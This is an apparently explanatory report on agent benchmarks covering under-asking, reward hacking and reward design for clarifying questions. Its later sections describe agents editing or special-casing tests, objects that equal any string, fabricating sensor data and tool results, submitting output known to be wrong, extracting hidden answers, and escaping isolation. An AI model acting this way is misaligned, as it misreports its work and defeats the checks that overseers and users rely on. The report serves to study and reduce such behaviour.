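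An agent that asks one good question and then goes quiet has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 33%. It scores more than twice as high as the agent with 50 questions, although both fail the task. Whether a user would agree depends on the job. By the inequality in the previous section, the right number of questions depends on the cost of answering and the damage from wrong work, and Ask-F1 contains neither. It treats a wasted question the same way whether the agent is formatting a report or editing billing records. (Whether an agent can game the metric is a matter for a later section.)

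### How four models did

The Scale AI team tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6. A task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The paper's running text gives the best pass rates with the asking tool as 38% on SQL and 12% on software, but its results table has 39.3% and 9.4%. The figures below follow the table. (A chart in the paper shows a best score of 24%, which combines the two halves.)

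| Task type and model | Pass rate, all information given | Pass rate, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| SQL: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| SQL: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
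| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The large drop in pass rates overstates how often agents fail to ask, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Suppose an agent has a 0.61 probability of finding each of four gaps, independently. It would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of tasks, which is close to Claude's 39.3% on SQL. Recall is a better measure of how often agents fail to ask. By that measure, the four models left between 39% and 86% of the gaps unresolved on SQL and between 64% and 77% on software.

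An appendix gives results for six more models, but not their pass rates when they had all the information. GPT-5.5 has the best combined pass rate, at 29%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 27%. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 32%, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and its recall (the share of gaps an agent asks about) was 55%, up from 27%. Better coding may explain part of the rise in the pass rate, but would be unlikely to double recall on its own. The failure can therefore shrink quickly from one model to the next, though Claude's recall hardly changed between versions 4.6 and 4.7.

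### Three ways of failing

HiL-Bench also used a judge model to sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by type. The judge's labels were very consistent when it repeated the work, but its agreement with human readers is less certain because this was only spot-checked. HiL-Bench describes three patterns of failure, which roughly correspond to the three model developers.

The GPT models tended to act confidently on wrong beliefs. They asked between one and two questions per task, although a task has nearly four gaps on average, and being able to ask barely changed how they failed. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column named economic_resilience to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation explicitly stated that the column did not exist in the production database.

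Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem and then didn't resolve it. The paper counts pursuing the wrong goal or making up information as alignment failures. In nine of Claude's 20 such failures on SQL tasks (45%) when it had nobody to ask, it had clear evidence that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway. With the asking tool available, it did this in eight of 20 (40%). The numbers are too small to support much, but they give no sign that being able to ask fixed the problem.

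Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only about a third of them targeted a gap. The tool did make it stall less. Without the tool, over half of its tool-use failures on SQL came from never making the decisive call, whereas with it, most came from making a wrong call. On software tasks, it asked 2.7 questions per task and resolved about a third of the gaps.

### Ambiguous searches

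In *InteractComp*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on web search questions whose wording fits more than one answer. Annotators picked an obscure target and a better-known thing that resembles it, then wrote a question using only what the two have in common. A simulated user has the details that would single out the target, but answers only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". At each step, the agent can search, ask the user a question or give an answer. Each of the 210 questions has a short answer that is easy to check.

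The best accuracy was 71.50% when the models were given all the details, but only 13.73%, by GPT-5, when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. Low accuracy without asking is partly by design, because the annotators rewrote any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking. Surprisingly, though, the models mostly didn't ask even though they could. Raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 increased accuracy only from 14% to 20%, since the models hardly used the extra rounds. Requiring them to ask before answering increased it from 14% to 40%.

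If those figures are comparable, the models fall short in two ways. They lost the difference between 14% and 40% by not asking. The remaining gap to about 70% probably comes from asking the wrong questions or using the answers poorly. InteractComp is demanding in this respect because a yes-or-no reply helps only if the agent already has a good hypothesis to test.

Deng and colleagues also report that accuracy stayed at around 6% to 14% over 15 months of model releases, while scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard but complete search questions, rose sevenfold. Their comparison ends with GPT-5 and its contemporaries from 2025. Scores on HiL-Bench jumped between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the stagnation may not have continued.

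### Orders on a phone

Phone agents can fail to seek information they need without anything visibly going wrong. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 240 tasks across 25 phone apps, with instructions at four levels of clarity. In its example, a user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The *detailed* instruction lists every tap, and the *standard* one gives the full order but not the steps. The *incomplete* instruction is just to order a Filet-O-Fish meal, and the *ambiguous* one is to order a hamburger meal. A simulated user knows the full order and can answer the agent's questions.

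The benchmark defines the gap as the requirements in the user's intent that the instruction leaves out, and scores the agent on how many of all the requirements the result meets. The first two levels have no gap, so failures there suggest trouble with following or planning steps. In the last two, the agent also has to find out what is missing. The type of missing detail matters too. If the app requires the user to choose a drink, the agent at least reaches a screen where it has to pick one. But the app has a default for ice, so an agent that never opens that menu will place a valid order with ice in it, and a check that only looks for a completed order would count this as a success.

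### The newest models

The most recent measurements come from *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026), which uses 74 web tasks from existing benchmarks. In 38 the agent gathers information on live websites, and in 36 it takes an action, such as booking a stay, on a copy of a real site. A language model plays 44 people, such as a retired person or a busy manager, and rewrites each task as that person might ask for it. The rewritten requests often leave things out, and the same model answers up to five questions from the agent per task.

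Across nine models, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones. Users left out requirements mostly on the information tasks, but only two models asked a question in more than 5% of conversations on those tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% (35 of 152) and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8% (18 of 152).

Only 24% of the 609 questions that the nine models asked concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the questions about things the user had already stated were probably still useful. On the action tasks, agents asked questions in 78% of the conversations in which the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation. A question such as "shall I send this offer?" repeats what the user has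 said, but it is also what the user requested. The classification also relies on a judge model, and human annotators agreed with it less on what a user had raised than on whether the work met a requirement.

Comparing conversations with and without questions can't show whether asking helps these agents, because they ask more often on harder tasks. Li and colleagues therefore reran GPT-6 Astra with a rule that it had to ask at least one question before acting. The agent went from asking on 38% of the rewritten requests to asking on all of them, but the share of requirements met went from 0.434 to 0.421, which is within the noise. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, that share fell from 0.583 to 0.472. The rule therefore showed no benefit, and the evidence that it did harm is weak, because only six tasks changed result, five from pass to fail and one from fail to pass.

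This looks like the opposite of the InteractComp result, where forcing the agent to ask nearly tripled accuracy. But the two benchmarks differ in how much asking can help. In InteractComp, the agent lacks one fact it needs to answer correctly, and the simulated user has that fact. In PersonaCUABench, 1,230 conversations scored below the original instruction, and 59.9% of them lost points chiefly because the agent addressed something the user had said but got it wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on things the user never mentioned.

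The simulated users' answers were also worse. They added details absent from the task in 78% of their replies and contradicted the task in 9%. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent had succeeded on the original request without asking a question. Even when an agent on an information task asked about a requirement the user had left out, it met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases.

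So an agent that seldom asks may be doing about as well as it can if the answers are unreliable. But forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask more also failed to draw out more of what users had left unsaid on the information tasks, where the share of requirements users raised went from 0.757 to 0.740. For this model, at least, knowing what to ask seems to be a bigger obstacle than willingness to ask.

### Real coding sessions

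All of these benchmarks use simulated users, and most plant the gaps deliberately. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often gaps occur in practice. Annotators read 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between real users and coding agents. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out a requirement that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions, 52% could have been inferred from what the project or the session had already shown.

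The annotators recorded when requirements appeared but not how often the agent asked for them, so this is evidence about the need for information rather than the rate of asking. It does suggest that asking is only part of the remedy. For about half of the missing requirements, a good agent would have looked more carefully instead of asking the user. The true share could be lower, because annotators who know how a session turned out may overestimate how much was foreseeable. For the rest, asking might have helped if the user already knew the answer, but some requirements occur to people only when they see the first version.

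Deployed coding agents have tools for asking the user questions, such as AskUserQuestion in Anthropic's Claude Code. HiL-Bench claims that agents rarely use these tools at the right time, but for deployed agents it relies on comments from well-known practitioners and gives no counts.

Liu and colleagues also built TiGanEval, a benchmark that tests how well agents find requirements by investigating rather than asking. Each of its 64 tasks has five requirements, and the opening instruction covers at most two. The simulated user doesn't know the rest, so asking is of little use, and the agent has to work them out from code, records and experiments. The eight strongest models met all five requirements on their first submission 53 to 67 percentage points less often than when the instruction spelled them out. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate, for instance, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%.

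An audit of 100 failures, some by weaker models, traced 72 to mishandled evidence. In 21 of them, the agent never fixed a violation that its own test had shown. Only five failures occurred mainly because the agent never ran the decisive check. Agents in this setting do seek information but often fail to act on it, much like Claude on the SQL tasks.

### Why do agents ask too little?

These benchmarks show that agents often fail to ask for information they need, but they don't show that training on task success alone causes this failure. They test finished models, whose developers combined many kinds of training. Several other explanations also fit the results, and some overlap with the outcome-reward explanation.

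Deng and colleagues attribute the skipped questions to overconfidence. Their experiment with forced questions partly supports this, because it shows that the models could benefit from questions they would otherwise have skipped, but it doesn't show why they skipped them. A model may be confident in its answer, or it may be unsure and answer out of habit. The GPT failures on HiL-Bench look like overconfidence, while the cases in which Claude submitted work it had reason to think was wrong look like habit. Overconfidence may also be a product of training. Kalai and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, argue that right-or-wrong grading rewards a confident guess over an admission of doubt. If they are right, overconfidence is one way such grading leads to skipped questions, not a separate cause.

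Instructions clearly affect whether agents seek the information they need. In PersonaCUABench, agents asked in 78% of the action-task conversations where the user wanted to review first, but in only 16% of those where the user told them to go ahead. Liu and colleagues ran the same models with two system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. One told the agent to treat the user's request as the complete specification. The other told it to treat the request as evidence, investigate, and ask when needed. For the eight strongest models, the second prompt raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points. This is a large effect for a change of wording, though it reflects investigation as well as asking.

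The Scale AI team ran every model it tested in the same agent software, yet on SQL tasks Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14%. A difference that large most likely comes from the models rather than the prompt, though a shared prompt could still explain some of the shortfall they have in common.

The effect of training data is harder to assess. The Scale AI team suggests that models have absorbed so much general engineering practice that they fill gaps in software tasks with common patterns, whereas gaps in SQL tasks are more subject-specific and easier to recognise. Their results only partly fit this explanation, since four of the ten models they list, including all three GPT models, resolved a larger share of the gaps in software tasks than in SQL tasks.

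The training tasks themselves may also lead agents to ask too little. If nearly every task is complete as written, questions rarely improve the result, and the agent has little chance to learn when they would. This would hold for almost any reward, including one that values the user's time. The silent user in the previous section presents a similar problem, since asking just wastes a turn. A model trained on complete tasks with an outcome reward might ask too little because of the tasks, the reward or both, and we couldn't tell which from its behaviour on a benchmark.

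An experiment could separate these two explanations. A developer would keep the outcome reward, replace some of the complete tasks with underspecified ones, and supply a simulated user who answers questions. If the agent then learned to ask about the gaps, the main problem would have been the lack of such tasks. If it learned to ask about everything, or to ask in ways that ignored how the user wanted to interact with it, the problem would be what the reward leaves out.

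## How do agents pass the success check without doing the task?

HiL-Bench is designed to stop agents from passing by guessing. Many success checks are less strict, and an agent can get full marks without doing the task. It may submit nothing, make up a missing input, or fit its output to the tests.

### Checkers that accept an empty answer

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular benchmarks, including tau-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. The checker passes the agent if the database is unchanged. An agent that returns only empty replies meets this condition, so it passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline tasks and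 6% of the retail ones. Its 38% score on the airline tasks is higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

An agent that looks up the fare rules and explains to the customer why it is refusing a request gets the same mark as one that stays silent. On a few other tasks (2% of airline and 3.6% of retail), the checker searches the reply for text from the database, so an agent can pass by printing the entire database.

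The audit found similar flaws in other benchmarks. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the judge model accepted an empty reply wherever the reference answer was "N/A". SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files inside without the password. An agent that replaced each test with the assertion that 1 equals 1 would have scored 100%.

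An audit like this shows what a checker would accept, but not what agents do. Flaws in the checker matter more when agents are trained on its score. For example, tau-bench gives an agent 1 for doing nothing on an impossible request and 0 for wrongly changing the ticket, so training on these requests could teach an agent to do nothing whenever a request looks doubtful.

### Making up a missing input

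*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that carry out scientific research, describes a task in which the sensor data file had nine column headings and no data. Claude still reported loading 2,400 rows and gave statistics for them, including a bearing temperature of 62.3°C and a speed of 1,487 revolutions per minute. A checker that looked only for a complete, well-formatted report would pass this report.

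An agent can meet a task's format requirements with made-up results. *PRBench* (2026), in which agents reproduce published physics papers, describes an agent that wrote most of a simulation but didn't use it for the figures. Its plotting scripts instead used a decay formula with hard-coded constants. The files met the format requirements, but a comparison with the true values showed that several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

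Agents don't always notice that an input is missing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) varied how a tool failed. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value for lack of permission, agents asserted a value in 30% to 47% of cases, depending on the system prompt. When the tool reported a server error, they did so in at most 1.2% of cases. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found a similar pattern. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times made up a result in 7.0% of cases and admitted failure in 82.2%. Most agents that made up results had never retried.

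Inattention doesn't explain every case. *SciIntegrity-Bench* attributes its cases to pressure to deliver, and in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* the overall rate was highest under the system prompt that most firmly demanded a final answer. Agents that notice missing information may still act dishonestly. In an addition task from *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), an earlier number had dropped out of the agent's context. A GPT-5.6 agent answered 3090 instead of the correct 6392, without mentioning the missing number. The Claude agents mentioned it but still used an invalid substitute.

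### Tests that contradict the specification

On an ordinary coding benchmark, someone has to read a patch to tell whether it passed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by altering the tests so that no honest solution can pass. It instructs the agent to follow the written specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop if it finds a flawed test. The pass rate therefore measures how often the agent cheats.

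Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in two ways. A *one-off* change replaces one expected value, so a test that required f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5. A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5. Each version covers 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 short programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. For SWE-bench, they dropped any altered test that the reference repair or an empty patch could pass. Agents can read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures.

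GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some of that difference may be due to tools, which agents had for the SWE-bench tasks but not for the LiveCodeBench problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

Some one-off passes may come from agents that took the test as a correction to the specification. That explanation is much less plausible for the conflicting tasks, since no sensible function returns two different answers for the same input. In one of them, a test for the web framework Django required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in a new type of object that counted as equal to any string, so both checks passed. Other agents wrote code that counted the test's calls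 to a function and changed the answer on the second call, or code that recognised the test's input. The simplest method, editing the test, accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 (also from OpenAI) used a mixture of methods.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the test files read-only preserved those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but it didn't stop the other methods of cheating.

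The wording of the instructions also affected how often models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop at a flawed test and not tailor its code to pass. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 66% to 54% when Zhong and colleagues tightened the prompt.

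### Cheating by later models

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench problems from ImpossibleBench. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). They always cheated by writing a special case into the solution, and no model passed a conflicting task, which a single special case can't satisfy. On the one-off tasks alone, Sonnet's rate was 43%, far above GPT-5's 2.9%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Ghosh gave the agents tools and allowed three submissions instead of ten.

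*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models on twenty tasks and saw attempts at reward hacking on all but two of the tasks. It concludes from Claude Opus 4.8's results that recent Claude models no longer have the problem users had reported in earlier ones. Sonnet 5.5's results suggest that this conclusion was premature.

The same study found that more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible tasks whose original versions were easy. The two findings may be compatible. Difficulty makes honest success less likely on a solvable task, so a shortcut gains more. On an impossible task, a difficult codebase mostly makes a working cheat harder to find.

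Models also cheat on tests that nobody has deliberately broken. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models look for hidden strings in simulated computer systems, under rules about which routes they may take. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the evaluations covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs.

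When cheating is common enough, evaluators can no longer tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

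METR's usual method counts attempts that pass the check without doing the task as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but removes all the data for several of the longest tasks.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It believes, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly beyond the state of the art, so the highest figure appears to result from the cheating. The model also had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in the same agent software, though METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect such rates.

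### What an outcome reward teaches on a broken task

An agent that can't do a task as specified has two honest options, which are to ask the user or to report the problem. An outcome reward pays for neither. Suppose that in the export example the user wants to keep a customer with no address, but a faulty test requires the program to drop the row. The agent can read the test this time. Four attempts might go like this:

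| What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the blank-cell repair and reported the faulty test | 0 | −0.58 |
| Asked the user about the contradiction, then wrote the blank-cell repair | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrote the blank-cell repair and submitted it without comment | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrote the blank-cell repair, plus a line that drops the test's customer | 1 | +1.73 |

If the agent cheats in some attempts at a broken task, GRPO with only an outcome reward makes cheating more likely and makes reporting the problem or asking a question less likely. If it cheats in none of them, training on that task changes nothing. This is a deduction from the advantage formula. The harm in practice depends on how many training tasks are broken and how often the model already tries to cheat.

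In the underspecified tasks from earlier sections, asking the user raises the agent's chance of passing. When HiL-Bench plants a contradiction, for example, the simulated user's answer agrees with the hidden test. In a broken task, the test itself is faulty and the user's answer can't change the grade, so asking earns no more reward than it would if the user never replied. Outside training, the question would be well worth asking, because a real user could correct the test or tell the agent to ignore it.

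Agents have also exceeded their authorisation outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got around their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four contributing patterns and proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

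### Giving the agent a way out

ImpossibleBench tested whether agents cheat less when they can end the run. In the standard set-up, agents were instructed to stop if they found a flawed test, but stopping didn't end the run, and they kept getting feedback on their failed submissions. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run immediately by submitting the string "flag_for_human_intervention". On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped relatively little.

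Cheating by the two OpenAI models fell by at least three-quarters once they could flag the task and leave. This is good evidence that offering a way out can reduce exploitation without retraining. It is weaker evidence about conversation with a user, because nobody replied to the flag. Offering the option also repeated the suggestion that the task might contain errors, which may account for some of the drop.

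Gomez tried to separate the effect of a reporting channel from the effect of a rule. The experiment used nine programming problems that are solvable but have defective checkers, which reject valid solutions or contain wrong data. Some agents had a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority. Some had a written policy that prohibited editing the tests and hard-coding the answers. Across eight models, with 360 runs in each condition, the rates of reward hacking were:

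| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No written policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The policy reduced hacking more than the tool did, but the tool still cut it by between a third and a half, with or without the policy. Agents solved about as many problems with both measures as with neither (52.5% against 50.6%), so they weren't using the tool to avoid hard work. Of 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect.

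However, it's unclear how much of the reduction in hacking came from the tool itself, because its instructions also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. Gomez had also excluded six models that hacked in fewer than 8% of the initial runs, so 23.6% overstates the rate for models in general. The effect also varied by model. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more often with either measure alone than with neither, and improved only with both.

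An option to report a problem can also fail to prevent cheating when something else in the instructions favours passing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could report. The instructions forbade cheating. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, cheated 7% of the time. When Vaid added to the instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%). The added sentence states the rule that an outcome reward applies in training, though a prompt and a reward needn't have the same effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

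Agents often don't report the defects they find. In Gomez's experiment, they raised a concern about the checker or tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but in their submitted answers in only 11.8%. They could have included the concern in the answer whether or not they had a reporting tool.

Asking agents for a report helps reveal their shortcuts. Ghosh requested a final report after each of 55 cheats, and every report named the special case. Without such a request, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of 52 cases, although they mostly wrote no visible text while they worked. A model can describe a shortcut without admitting fault. When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. But a plain description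 would be enough to warn a user that the work is unfinished. In Ghosh's experiment, the run ended as soon as the tests passed, so the user got no report unless someone asked for one.

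## What changed when one agent was also rewarded for good questions and for following user preferences?

Experiments that Sun and colleagues published in November 2025 and later revised help show whether agents ask too few questions because of the outcome reward or because their training tasks already include all the information they need. The researchers trained a model on vague requests, with a simulated user available to answer questions. One version was rewarded only for completing the task. Others were also rewarded for asking questions that were easy to answer, for following the user's preferences about communication, or for both.

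The method, called PPP, rewards productivity, proactivity and personalization. The model was Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

### Vague requests and particular users

The training environment, UserVille, makes precise tasks vague in the standard way, by instructing a model to rewrite them with at most one key detail. On average, software issues shrink from 194 words to 11, and search questions from 97 to 18. For example, one search question is which company in Nepal employed a certain biotechnologist. It includes a date, his time in the United States, and a description of a 2021 article he wrote with eight co-authors. The vague version is only which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal.

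During training, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano simulates users with 12 of the 20 interaction preferences. One user wants short questions, another wants detailed ones, another wants at least three, and another wants none. Others answer only at the start, or only when the agent offers options.

Sun and colleagues held the other eight preferences back for testing. These concern the form of a question. For example, it must be in Italian, be in capital letters, include a joke, or use the JSON data format. Good results on these eight show that the agent can follow unfamiliar instructions about form, but they are weaker evidence that it would respect an unfamiliar preference about when to interrupt.

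Each training task appears 13 times: 12 times in vague form, once for each training preference, and once in precise form. The precise copy gives the agent some practice with tasks where it doesn't need to ask questions.

The simulator also grades how much effort the agent's questions demand. There are three grades:

- *Low effort*: the question is easy to answer and directly addresses missing information.
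- *Medium effort*: the user cannot answer the question.
- *High effort*: the question is difficult for the user to answer.

In the export example, asking whether to keep a row with a blank cell for a customer without an address would be low effort. Asking which software release introduced the bug would be medium effort if the precise version didn't mention it. Asking the user how to treat every kind of incomplete record would probably be high effort. An unanswerable question gets a milder grade than a difficult one because "I don't know" is a quick reply.

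The agent trained on two kinds of task. In the first, it only reads a software project and lists the functions that need to change, because full repairs take too much computing power for training. The score is an F1, calculated like Ask-F1 but against the functions that the real repair changed. In the second, the agent answers hard search questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, and a judge model compares its answer with the reference answer. The tests used 488 software issues and 100 search questions.

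### Three rewards in one number

The reward for an attempt is a plain sum:

$$R = R_{\text{Prod}} + R_{\text{Proact}} + R_{\text{Pers}}.$$

$R_{\text{Prod}}$ is the outcome reward. $R_{\text{Proact}}$ adds 0.05 for good questions, and subtracts 0.1 for a medium-effort question and 0.5 for a high-effort one. $R_{\text{Pers}}$ subtracts an amount that depends on which preference the agent broke. It subtracts 0.1 for a long question to a user who wanted short ones, 0.5 for a question without options to a user who only picks from options, and 1 for any question to a user who wanted none.

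The formula for the advantage, as Sun and colleagues print it, first clips $R$ to between 0 and 1, so that anything above 1 counts as 1 and anything below 0 counts as 0. Here are four attempts at the export bug for a user who likes short questions, if the task reward is 1 for a correct repair and 0 otherwise:

| Attempt | Task | Effort | Preference | Sum | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
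| Fixed the bug after a short, easy question | 1 | +0.05 | no penalty | above 1 | 1 |
| Fixed the bug after a long but easy question | 1 | +0.05 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fixed the bug after a long, difficult question | 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Failed after a long, difficult question | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |

With the ordinary GRPO formula, the four attempts get advantages of about +1.00, +0.88, −0.45 and −1.42. The third attempt fixed the bug, but training makes attempts like it less likely because it burdened the user. A reward for task success alone would have given all three successful attempts the same positive advantage.

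Clipping removes any bonus on a complete success, so an agent gets 1 whether it repairs the bug without asking or after asking a short, easy question. A lucky guess earns the same credit as an informed repair, as it did under the outcome reward.

Clipping also removes the penalties from failed attempts. An agent that fails after asking five difficult questions gets 0, the same as one that fails without asking anything. If every attempt in a group fails, the agent can't learn from the penalties to bother the user less, but the bonus can still have an effect. Suppose all four attempts fail and one of them asked a good question without breaking a preference. The rewards are then 0.05, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the difference, so the attempt with the question gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single success among three failures would get. A larger bonus would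 give the same advantage.

These effects are weaker when the task score can fall between 0 and 1. On code localisation, an agent that names some of the right functions might score 0.6, so both the bonus and small penalties can still change its reward. If training used the same F1 score as the tests, clipping probably mattered less for code localisation than for the search questions.

Some preference penalties cancel all or nearly all of the reward for a correct repair. For the user who wants no questions, a correct repair after one good question scores $1 + 0.05 - 1 = 0.05$, so guessing without asking is the better policy if it succeeds more than about one time in twenty. For the user who wants at least three questions, each missing question subtracts 1. A correct repair after one good question then sums to −0.95 and is clipped to 0, which is no more than the agent gets for failing. Few real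 users would rank their preferences about questions so far above getting the work done.

Sun and colleagues say that they chose the coefficients by experiment, to balance the agent's questioning and to prevent reward hacking.

### What each reward changed

Sun and colleagues trained versions of the agent without one or both of the added rewards. They tested each on vague requests and averaged the results over the 20 preferences. In the table below, "effort" is the percentage of sessions that the simulator graded as low effort, and "preference" is the percentage in which the agent followed the user's preference.

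| Agent | Code: task | Code: effort | Code: preference | Search: task | Search: effort | Search: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
| Success only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |
| Success and preference | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 | 23.00 | 44.79 | 77.18 |
| Success and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 | 26.60 | 47.42 | 55.48 |
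| All three (PPP) | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |
| GPT-5 | 55.83 | 36.60 | 12.96 | 22.50 | 43.15 | 71.36 |

On code localisation, the agent scored 56.77 with success-only training and 56.26 with PPP, so the added rewards barely changed its task success. On search, PPP scored 1.18 points higher, but that difference could easily be chance, since there were 100 search questions and the table has no margins of error.

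Judging by the final scores, training on task success alone made the agent clearly worse only at following preferences. The preference score fell by 11.64 points on code and 16.55 on search, while the effort score fell by only 1.25 points on code and rose by 2.00 on search. Sun and colleagues conclude more broadly that optimising only for the task harms the agent's interaction with users, and they describe a notable decline in both qualities during training.

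Each added reward improved the quality it measured, but on code it also made the other quality worse than success-only training did. Adding only the effort reward lowered the preference score to 47.25, ten points below the success-only agent's, and adding only the preference reward lowered the effort score to 37.75, nearly five points below. Neither drop occurred on search. PPP, which used both rewards, kept most of the benefits of each, although on code it scored about 12 points lower on effort and 5 lower on preferences than the agent given only the corresponding reward.

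Rewarding the agent for following preferences, but not for limiting the user's effort, also seems to have hurt its task performance. That version scored about three points lower than PPP on code and nearly four lower on search. Sun and colleagues think this is because it asked many burdensome questions instead of asking about the real obstacle.

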